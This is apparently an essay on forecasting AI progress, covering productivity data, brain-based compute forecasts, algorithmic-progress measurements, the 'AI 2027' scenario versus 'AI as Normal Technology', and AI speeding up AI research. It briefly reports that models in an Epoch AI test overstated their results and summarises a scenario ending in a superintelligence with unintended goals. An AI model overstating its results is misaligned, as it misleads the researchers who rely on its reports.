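Syverson doubts that AI started the acceleration, because investment in AI was still tiny compared with the economy when the acceleration began. Americans were also changing jobs and founding companies at an unusual rate as the pandemic ended, which fits the timing better. He thinks AI may be contributing by now. The Decoder adds that building data centres may also be a cause, since it raises GDP whether or not anyone uses them productively.

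If AI is causing the faster productivity growth, the speedup should be largest in the industries that use AI most. Syverson compared each industry's AI use in 2025 with the change in its contribution to productivity growth since 2019. Contributions did rise more in industries that use more AI, but with so few industries this could easily be chance. Retail weakened the pattern because it uses little AI and its productivity still rose a lot. Without retail the relationship is more than twice as strong, but Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient industry is "thin statistical ice".

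The effect Acemoglu predicts would be too small to see in these figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, then revised this to 4.9 per cent. The revision raised estimated output per hour for that quarter by about 0.3 per cent, nearly half of what Acemoglu expects AI to add in a decade. A fall in productivity growth back to 1.5 per cent would therefore be consistent with his estimate and with one three times as large.

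Low productivity figures would not refute the optimists either. Firms that adopt a new technology spend years retraining staff and reorganising, and official statistics count the cost of this work but not the value of what it creates. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, a pattern that Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson called the productivity J-curve. They found that the low phase may have lasted well over a decade for some earlier technologies. In his July essay, Acemoglu recalled Robert Solow's 1987 joke that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity later grew at nearly 3 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004.

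The statistics may become more informative fairly soon if AI advances quickly. In Korinek and colleagues' model, almost all of the difference between the modest and extreme scenarios appears after 2027.

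## Forecasts based on the human brain

Many forecasters who don't judge future AI by today's machines have used the human brain instead. The brain is a physical object, so whatever people can do with their minds is possible with a brain's resources. If we knew how much computing a brain does and how fast computers were improving, we could estimate when computers could do as much.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, tells the history of these forecasts as a series of imagined conversations in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The first is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated how much computing the retina does and scaled this up to about 10 trillion (10<sup>13</sup>) operations per second for the whole brain. Moravec expected supercomputers to be that fast by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive around the same time. Supercomputers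 reached that speed early, but in 2010 no program was close to human intelligence.

### Kurzweil's forecast for 2029

Kurzweil used a higher figure in 1999, in the book that started his quarrel with Denton, Dembski and Searle. He assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>. He then extended Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to estimate when cheap computers would match the brain, and added some years for the software. He concluded that human-level AI would arrive in 2029. Erdil calls this perhaps the most famous forecast of its kind.

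In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that a computer as powerful as the brain would cost $1,000 in 2023. A graphics card at roughly that price could by then do a few hundred trillion low-precision calculations per second, about a fiftieth of what his prediction required. The shortfall hardly mattered, because AI companies train their models on thousands of chips at once. He was further off about the software, which he expected to come from scanning the brain.

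Kurzweil kept his forecast of 2029 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and he still stands by it according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report from September 2026. Nobody can check the forecast for another three years. It looked extreme in 1999, but well-informed people now give both earlier and later dates. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, he will have been right about the importance of computing power and lucky that his other errors mattered so little.

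### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a much more elaborate forecast, often called "Bio Anchors". Its subject was "transformative AI", which the blog Cold Takes defines as AI powerful enough to bring us into "a new, qualitatively different future". Moravec and Kurzweil had mostly considered how fast a computer must be to run a mind. Cotra wanted to know how much training compute, or total arithmetic operations, it would take to produce one. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

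Nobody knew the answer for transformative AI, so she used several biological comparisons, or anchors:

- **A lifetime.** If a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, it performs about 10<sup>24</sup> in the billion seconds it takes a person to reach the age of about 30.
- **Evolution.** This anchor counts the operations in the brains of all animals throughout evolutionary history. It ignores everything except nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total. Cotra's figure was about 10<sup>41</sup>, but estimates of this kind go up to 10<sup>45</sup>.
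- **A neural network as powerful as the brain.** The cost of training one depends on how long it must act before it finds out whether it did well. If that takes a year instead of a second, each attempt costs about 30 million times as much. Cotra made separate estimates for short, medium and long periods.
- **The genome.** Here the network's adjustable numbers hold about as much information as human DNA.

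Cotra weighted each anchor and combined them into a probability distribution over the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. She then estimated how fast chips would get cheaper, how fast budgets would grow, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the compute needed. Transformative AI becomes affordable once budgets can buy enough compute to train it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that she estimated a 10 per cent chance of this by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

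In 2022 Cotra brought her own median forward to 2040. The next year Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, and got a median of 2043. In 2025 John Crox put newer measurements into Davidson's model and got 2030.

### One wrong number

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He thought most of it had held up remarkably well. Cotra had more or less predicted the boom in data centres, and AI had improved fairly smoothly as developers used more computing. He blamed the forecast's late date mainly on her estimate of algorithmic progress, or how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result.

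Forecasters multiply the amount of computing by its efficiency to get "effective compute". Cotra and Davidson had expected this to grow 3.6-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI's later figures it grew 10.7-fold. They expected better algorithms to contribute a factor of about 1.3 a year, but the actual factor was about 3. That underestimate accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from smaller errors, such as overlooking that training runs would get longer.

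Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown retrained image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The computing needed fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers had been able to work directly on the image test, which they could not do with a transformative AI that did not exist.

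That reason for an adjustment was sensible, but the adjustment turned out to be in the wrong direction. Even without it, her estimate would have been too low, because a halving every 16 months is only a factor of 1.7 a year.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Better measurements came later. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the computing needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 a year from 2012 to 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a factor of about 6 a year. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. Then they looked at families of models that a developer had trained in the same way but with different amounts of computing, to see how much capability extra computing adds.

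On their scale, multiplying the computing by *e* (about 2.7) raised capability by 0.168 units on average. The best models were improving by 0.297 units a year more than their extra computing could explain. To get the same improvement from computing alone, developers would have had to multiply it by

*e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6

every year. The weak point is the 0.168, which comes from only three families of four models each, all made by Meta. One family alone implies a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked only at the models that used their computing most efficiently, they got a factor of 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

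A range this wide has a large effect on any forecast that uses it. Suppose that human-level AI needs a trillion times GPT-3's effective compute, which is about the distance Alexander has in mind, and that the amount of computing grows 3.6-fold a year from 2020. The date then depends on the algorithms:

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
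| 1 (bottom of the 2025 range) | 3.6-fold | 2042 |
| 1.3 (Cotra's assumption) | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
| 3 (the 2024 measurement) | 10.8-fold | 2032 |
| 6 (the 2025 measurement) | 21.6-fold | 2029 |
| 50 (top of the 2025 range) | 180-fold | 2025 |

The real models are more complicated, and they give later dates if spending on AI slows. The match with Kurzweil's 2029 is a coincidence. At least the last row is wrong, since 2025 has passed.

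Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares new and old methods at different scales and finds that some of the most important improvements help large models far more than small ones. Over a decade, efficiency may have improved by a factor of thousands for large models but only about 20 for very small ones. A 20-fold gain in ten years is a factor of 1.35 a year, almost exactly what Cotra assumed, so her number may have been about right for small models but far too low for the large ones that mattered to her forecast.

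The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on whether one looks at the first model to reach a given level or the later ones that match it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the training compute needed to match an existing model fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Some of that drop probably reflects a few early models that used far more compute than they needed.

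Outsiders also often have to guess how much computing a company used. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates for its Claude models had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. If outsiders have overestimated the computing behind other recent models too, they have attributed to computing some of the progress that came from better methods, and even a factor of 6 could be too low.

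### Erdil's search for an algorithm

Erdil made a simpler calculation in the March 2025 essay that criticized economists for forecasting from present capabilities. He inferred from the brain that four things are enough for any mental task people can do: 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second to run, 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime, and a good enough learning algorithm. In his view, developers already had the first three for most tasks. Training runs had passed 10<sup>24</sup> operations about two years earlier. Since machines still could not do everything people do, he concluded that their algorithms were worse than the brain's.

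Evolution found the brain's algorithm by trial and error. Erdil calculated from the physical limits on computing that this cannot have taken more than 10<sup>45</sup> operations. Developers had used between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> operations in total by then. He had no way to tell how many more they would need, so he spread the probability evenly over the powers of ten in between. Finding the algorithm between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>31</sup> operations is then as likely as between 10<sup>43</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup>.

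He expected the total to grow a thousandfold, or three orders of magnitude, by the end of the decade. Starting from 10<sup>30</sup>, there are 15 orders of magnitude left, so the chance of success by 2030 is 3/15, or 20 per cent. He halved this to allow for the possibility that the whole approach was wrong.

More generally, if developers have already used 10<sup>*s*</sup> operations, the chance is 3/(45 − *s*):

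| Operations used so far | Chance by 2030 | Halved for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 16% | 8% |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 20% | 10% |
| 10<sup>35</sup> | 30% | 15% |
| 10<sup>40</sup> | 60% | 30% |

The starting point makes little difference within Erdil's own range. The last two rows, which go well beyond that range, show an odd feature of the method. Developers become more likely to succeed soon as they use more computing without success. Similarly, if a bus is certain to come within the hour and hasn't come after 55 minutes, it must come in the next five. The method has this kind of deadline because it assumes that 10<sup>45</sup> operations are always enough. Lindy's law has no deadline, so under it a long wait makes developers less likely to succeed soon.

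The even spread over powers of ten matters far more than the starting point. If Erdil had spread the probability evenly over the number of operations, nearly all of it would lie close to 10<sup>45</sup>, and the chance by 2030 would be about one in a trillion. His choice is an assumption, though a much more reasonable one when we don't know the rough size of a number.

Erdil thought the true chance was well above 10 per cent, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training. They also don't have to search blindly, as evolution did.

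### Twenty watts

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that counting the brain's operations is no more helpful for predicting when human-level AI will arrive than counting its watts. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but he points out that nobody would conclude from this that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers use power completely differently from brains. He argues that they use operations completely differently too.

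Yudkowsky thinks the amount of computing AI requires depends on how much its builders know. With enough knowledge, they could build a mind that uses fewer operations than a brain. To predict a date, we would need to know how fast that knowledge will grow and how much computing is needed at each stage, and no one has a graph of either.

Moravec's failure supports this, and so does Cotra's lifetime anchor, since training runs passed 10<sup>24</sup> operations without producing human-level AI. But the comparison with watts goes too far. Neural networks have improved fairly predictably as developers have trained them with more operations, so the amount of computing is informative. Yudkowsky also expected new kinds of methods to upset Cotra's calculation, but as of February 2026 Alexander did not think this had happened. Yudkowsky was still right that her date was too late.

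Yudkowsky did better when he tested Cotra's model on the past. If algorithms improved as slowly as Cotra assumed, someone with only the methods of 2006 could have matched the Go program AlphaGo with just 8 to 16 times as much computing. He didn't believe this. He suspected that such "tunable" numbers had helped the model reach a median forecast of 30 years, the traditional one for AI. The rate of algorithmic progress that he questioned in 2021 was the assumption that later proved wrong.

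Several other numbers in the model are just as hard to check. For example, Cotra estimated that machines were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, she based this partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, objected that most of these comparisons would have given about the same answer 20 years earlier or later, even though the estimate was supposed to describe 2020 algorithms.

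With so many adjustable numbers, forecasters can end up at a respectable date without meaning to. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, some other number might have changed to keep the result reasonable. Alexander doubted this, because she had used the only study of its kind available. In the reader's favor, her 2022 revision made about five other changes, so there was evidently some room to adjust the other numbers. Outsiders can't tell whether the reader is right, and Cotra may not be able to either.

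One remedy is to use ranges instead of single values. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticized the model for treating the rates of progress in chips and algorithms as fixed numbers. This made the model too confident, and it gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those now commonly forecast.

Another response is to use the method only to set limits on the date. Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, found it useful for this even though he accepted most of the specific criticisms. The brain shows that a certain amount of computing can be enough for human-level intelligence, which is a good reason not to rule out human-level AI once machines have that much, but not a good basis for predicting a particular year.

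### Late dates without a permanent limit

People who reject today's machines as a guide to AI's future often expect human-level AI soon, but the first view doesn't require the second. Erdil has argued as strongly as anyone that what AI can do now is "not the story". Yet *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him, put that chance above 50 per cent.

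*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports an even later date from a panel of experts and superforecasters, whose median for artificial general intelligence was 2050. The panel set a demanding standard, requiring AI to outperform the top 10 per cent of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a person costs. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before most of the year's big results in mathematics, so its members might give an earlier date now.

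## "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027"

Forecasters can agree that AI will become far more capable and still disagree about how soon it will change most people's lives. Two documents published twelve days apart in April 2025 take opposite sides on this. "AI 2027" is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and surpasses human experts in less than three years. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that even very advanced AI will take decades to transform society, as electricity did.

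### Four steps from a method to its effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they use "normal" for technologies as important as electricity and the internet, so they are not belittling AI. They mean that it is a tool that people can keep under control, and that it will change society through ordinary organisations at the speed those organisations can manage. They divide the route from a discovery to its effects into four steps. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates most of them with the work of lawyers:

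1. Invention: researchers develop a method that lets AI do more, such as a better language model.
2. Innovation: a company builds a product with it, such as a tool for legal research.
3. Adoption: a law firm decides to use the tool.
4. Diffusion: law firms in general use it, and change how they work to get the most out of it.

Each step has its own speed limit. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argued that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which is possible only where people already use it. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason. He also noted that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. His estimate of the gain in labour productivity, 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, is a quarter of that share of hours. For the last step, he gave the example of factory owners,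 who gained little from electricity until they reorganised the work around it.

Separate speed limits matter because speeding up one step may hardly affect the total time. Suppose a method takes one year to invent, two years to turn into a product and seven years to spread. If AI makes invention ten times as fast, the first step takes about five weeks, but the whole process still takes a little over nine years. Someone who expects faster change can answer that inventors would produce ninety years' worth of inventions in those nine years, and that some might speed up the other steps.

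Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on the slow spread of earlier technologies, not on the limits of today's AI. Part of their essay describes a world in which AI is "far more advanced than it is today". They do not claim that progress will stop there, but they decline to look further. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial society would be like, but futile to try to predict computers. Their forecast depends on AI spreading slowly, as electricity did. There is room for doubt, since AI might help a factory owner redesign the factory, which an electric motor could not do.

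In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They reduced it to the claim that a long causal chain lies between what AI can do and what it changes, and that benefits and risks arise only when people deploy it. They called this "a very weak claim" and acknowledged that many readers found it almost tautological. Hardly anyone would deny that the chain exists, but it does not follow that the changes will take "decades", because we cannot infer from the number of steps how long they will take.

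They also said then that the thesis would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the AI. For example, a company that discovers a drug with AI still has to test it on patients. By July 2026 one of them allowed for an exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, might cause one. This is the central event of "AI 2027". He takes the possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it", because he thinks that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

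### The scenario and its record

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they put numbers on many of the steps. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company that concentrates on building AI that can speed up the company's research. In the scenario, by early 2026 OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster than it would without its AI agents. The agents know more facts than any person and solve well-specified coding problems very quickly, but they are bad at even simple long tasks, such as beating a video game they have not played before.

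Progress in *AI 2027* then speeds up, because better AI does better research, which produces better AI. By the middle of 2027, agents do most of the company's research, and progress is ten times as fast as it would be without them. The agents create a superhuman AI researcher, and by the end of the year there is a superintelligence whose goals are not the ones its makers intended. The scenario has two endings, one more hopeful than the other.

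In "AI 2027", OpenBrain invents the AI, turns it into a tool and uses it. The feedback therefore runs inside one company and doesn't depend on adoption by other businesses, such as bakeries or law firms. Within the company, Narayanan and Kapoor's later steps take very little time.

The year in the title "AI 2027" was earlier than its authors' average forecast. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 before publication, though he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. Alexander and other members of the team expected it later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move more slowly in about four out of five possible futures.

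In February 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded their predictions for 2025. According to a summary by the technology company Apolo, progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Progress on a major coding test lagged, and the speed-up of AI research was far behind. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one writer took AI companies' revenue to be at 80 per cent of the prediction. Another pointed out that this figure averaged revenue, which was ahead of the prediction, with the companies' valuations.

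"AI 2027" covers 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, the same events would take 51 months and finish around July 2029. But the scenario describes accelerating progress, so a constant pace is an odd assumption. A single year in which AI research sped up sharply could make up most of the delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different lesson from Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 he wrote a similar scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". They call its predictions about technology "eerily accurate", but say its predictions about society were not even in the right direction overall, and Kokotajlo conceded this.

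### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on the speed-up came in November 2026, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied on an index that combines many tests into one scale, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

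Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust. Anthropic said the redacted information could help its competitors.

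The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put METR's result several months ahead of "AI 2027". The two measures have to be converted before they can be compared, because METR measured how fast the models improved, which depends on computing as well as on better methods, while the scenario's 50 per cent refers to better methods alone. If AI caused 80 per cent of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it raised the overall rate to about 1.7. If better methods had supplied between half and two thirds of the earlier progress, and computing kept growing as before, methods would have to improve between 2 and 2.5 times as fast as without AI. That is well above the 1.5 that the scenario gave its fictional company, OpenBrain, for early 2026. Starting from METR's lower figure of 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.5 or 1.6, which is close to the scenario's figure.

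The researchers must have sped up much more than their models' progress did. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Researchers need computing for their experiments as well as time to think. If labour and experiments matter equally and the computing is fixed, progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers have to do four times as much work to double the rate of progress and nine times as much to triple it. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when people make them faster. Cotra estimated, with great uncertainty, that Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

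Thomas Kwa of METR based his estimate on the amount of code instead. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that agents at least double a researcher's output if the code is as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

OpenAI's figures show how uneven the help is. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks people gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. An agent with a 46 per cent chance at each of a project's five tasks would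 finish all five unaided only about 2 per cent of the time. It could still save a great deal of work if a researcher repaired the failures.

Epoch AI tested whether models could do AI research without a human researcher. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The models had never seen the published method. They ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the best achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. The models also overstated their results.

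This is compatible with METR's finding, because an assistant can make a researcher much faster without having good ideas of its own. It counts against the later part of the scenario, in which agents take over the ideas too. But it tested only a single method, and newer models have come out since. In September OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also expected overall progress to rise more slowly than its figures for code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

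### AI in everyone else's work

Outside the AI companies, the figures for 2026 look much more like a normal technology's. Census Bureau surveys reported by Fortune in December found that about a quarter of American businesses use AI. The share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms, and use at work is rising gradually. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16 per cent used it every day. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before.

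People who expect faster change prefer to look at revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in the part of 2026 the figures cover.

The figures on users and the figures on spending can both be right. A firm that tries a chatbot once and a firm that spends millions on agents each count as one user in a survey, so spending can multiply while the number of users grows slowly. Surveys of workers' hours also leave out the hours an agent works by itself. But revenue shows only that customers expect to benefit, and AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own products.

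### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel has argued on both sides. For about a year and a half he maintained that AI would be less useful than people would expect from its test scores, because it could not learn on the job. A new employee is often little help for the first few weeks, but she becomes valuable as she learns which clients are touchy, which spreadsheet is wrong and what her boss dislikes. A language model that has finished training keeps little of what it learns from one task to the next unless someone writes it down, so it may do each task well in isolation and still be worse at the job than an average employee.

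This was a good argument from present machines, since it named a cause. But in November Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, announced that he had changed his forecast. Earlier in the year he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could plausibly arrive in 2027. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

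1. AI has become extremely good at problems where a computer can check the answer, as mathematics shows.
2. Much of AI research is like that, because a company can measure whether a new method produces a better model.
3. AI will therefore match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.
4. It will then fit as much progress into one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.
5. The result will be AI that is capable in general, as people are.

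Patel thinks AI research suits machines even better than mathematics does, because an AI company will accept a method that works for no known reason, while mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true. He also thinks that many advances in AI were available to anyone who connected existing ideas. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told him that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier than they did.

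Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still says that models lack basic abilities to learn, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium problem but "can't be my video editor". But he no longer assumes that this weakness will hold AI back until people find a way to fix it. If AI can do AI research without being able to learn a job, it may fix the weakness itself. Litt had changed his mind about mathematics for a similar reason.

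One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objected to the second step. Before a machine can improve a score, someone has to define a score that measures the right thing and that the machine can't game, and she considers this most of the work of building general AI. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that past discoveries have carried over from one measure to others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and it turned out to work for almost everything.

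The fourth and fifth steps are weaker. By his own account, the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 did not produce a model that could learn to be a video editor, so it isn't obvious that another advance of the same size would. Assuming that it would risks the first-step fallacy. But some newer evidence supports him. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models, including Fable 5.2, are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. A board game is much simpler than office work, but the ability that Patel found lacking in 2025 may be starting to appear without any help from automated researchers.

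### Direction, speed and scale

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the view behind scenarios like "AI 2027" into three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly lead to AI far more capable than any person at nearly all mental work, and the world will change radically very soon afterwards. Williams accepts the direction of each claim but doubts its speed and scale. He expects AI to improve itself and change society more slowly than the enthusiasts predict, and its abilities to remain uneven.

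He calls this "responsible AI scepticism" and distinguishes it from the kind that dismisses language models as parrots or claims that deep learning is about to hit a wall. One of his reasons is that extraordinary events are rare, so a prediction of the largest and fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. He doesn't regard this or any other sceptical argument as conclusive, and thinks that when society makes decisions, sceptics should take seriously the possibility that they are wrong. He also admits that the enthusiasts have a better record on capabilities than many of their critics, and cites the superforecasters' wrong forecast about the Olympiad gold medal.

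That record should weaken the argument from rarity for the first two claims, which are about capabilities. It matters less for the third, because it is too early for predictions of a transformed world to have been proved right.

People who agree about direction can also expect very different outcomes. Acemoglu and Amodei both expect AI to raise productivity, but their estimates of how much differ more than a hundredfold. Williams's position is useful mainly because it shows where the remaining disagreement lies. Nobody can check it until its supporters say how slow "slower" is, and five years and fifty years call for very different preparations.

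### What slow adoption is evidence of

Firms may be slow to adopt AI because it isn't good enough yet, or because organisations take a long time to start using things that are good enough. In the first case, slow uptake reflects the limits of present machines, and use could jump when better ones arrive. In the second, better machines would meet the same delays, so slow uptake now is also evidence about the future.

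There is evidence for both. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent on Epoch AI's own work tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. An employer who has to find and fix the rest may reasonably wait, for reasons unrelated to slow institutions.

But the machines improved enormously during 2026, as their time horizons and mathematical proofs show, while most measures of their use did not rise as sharply. If the quality of the machines had been the main obstacle, use would probably have jumped somewhere. Census figures show only a gradual rise, and the share of companies reporting an effect on profit in McKinsey's survey did not change. McKinsey published that survey in August, before some of the strongest models came out, so it may be too early to tell.

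AI companies are a useful comparison because they face few of the usual obstacles to adoption. Their staff understand the tools, can check much of the work automatically and don't need anyone's permission to change how they do it. According to Patel, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use agents most went from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. Adoption evidently doesn't have to take decades when conditions are this good. Conditions are rarely this good, however, and the difference between computing firms and other businesses in the Census figures suggests how much they matter.

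The delay also depends partly on what the AI can do. Companies now have to reorganise around AI because it cannot work out for itself how a company operates, so they choose its tasks, connect it to their files and appoint somebody to check the results. If a future system could learn a job as a new employee does, companies could assign it work and let it ask questions, and much of that reorganisation would be unnecessary. Patel's old objection about learning therefore matters to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument as well as to his own. Their comparison with electricity works well while AI needs a workplace built around it, but would be weaker if AI could adapt to existing workplaces.

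Some delays would remain however capable AI became. It takes time to learn whether a drug harms patients and to change laws, and voters and professional bodies may refuse to let a machine decide certain things at all. Adoption so far is therefore a better guide to how quickly AI will change hospitals and courts than to how quickly it will change bookkeeping, because a capable agent could do most bookkeeping with software that firms already have.

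## Governments acting on present and expected machines

A government that funds AI research or regulates AI relies on a forecast of what machines will do, even if nobody has written it down. Britain relied on a pessimistic forecast in the 1970s, and several recent laws are based, partly by accident, on the machines of 2023.

### The Lighthill report

By 1971 Britain's Science Research Council was getting more and more applications for AI research and wanted an outsider's view of the field. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow, to survey it. He spent 39 days on the job and charged £491.40, according to *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020). The council published his survey with other scientists' comments as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland et al., 1973).

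Lighthill approved of automation for definite purposes and of computer models of the brain. He put "building robots" between the two, and included in it programs that conversed or solved puzzles in toy worlds. He thought this work was worth funding mainly if it helped the other two, and he saw little sign that it had.

His description of the machines was bleak and mostly accurate. The best chess programs played like county club players. Reading handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", and the money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". A general-purpose problem solver seemed "as remote as ever".

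Dreyfus had made many of the same complaints, but Lighthill also identified a mathematical obstacle. Many programs searched through combinations of steps, and the number of combinations grows exponentially as the problem gets larger. With ten options at each step, there are a thousand sequences of three steps and a million of six, so a computer a thousand times as fast can search only three steps further. Lighthill found that programs succeeded only when people had put in a lot of knowledge about one narrow subject.

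Lighthill limited his forecast to about 25 years. Scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines more intelligent than people were possible by 2000. He sided with researchers who thought it unrealistic to expect general learning systems with a large store of knowledge before the end of the century. He was right, and in 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast".

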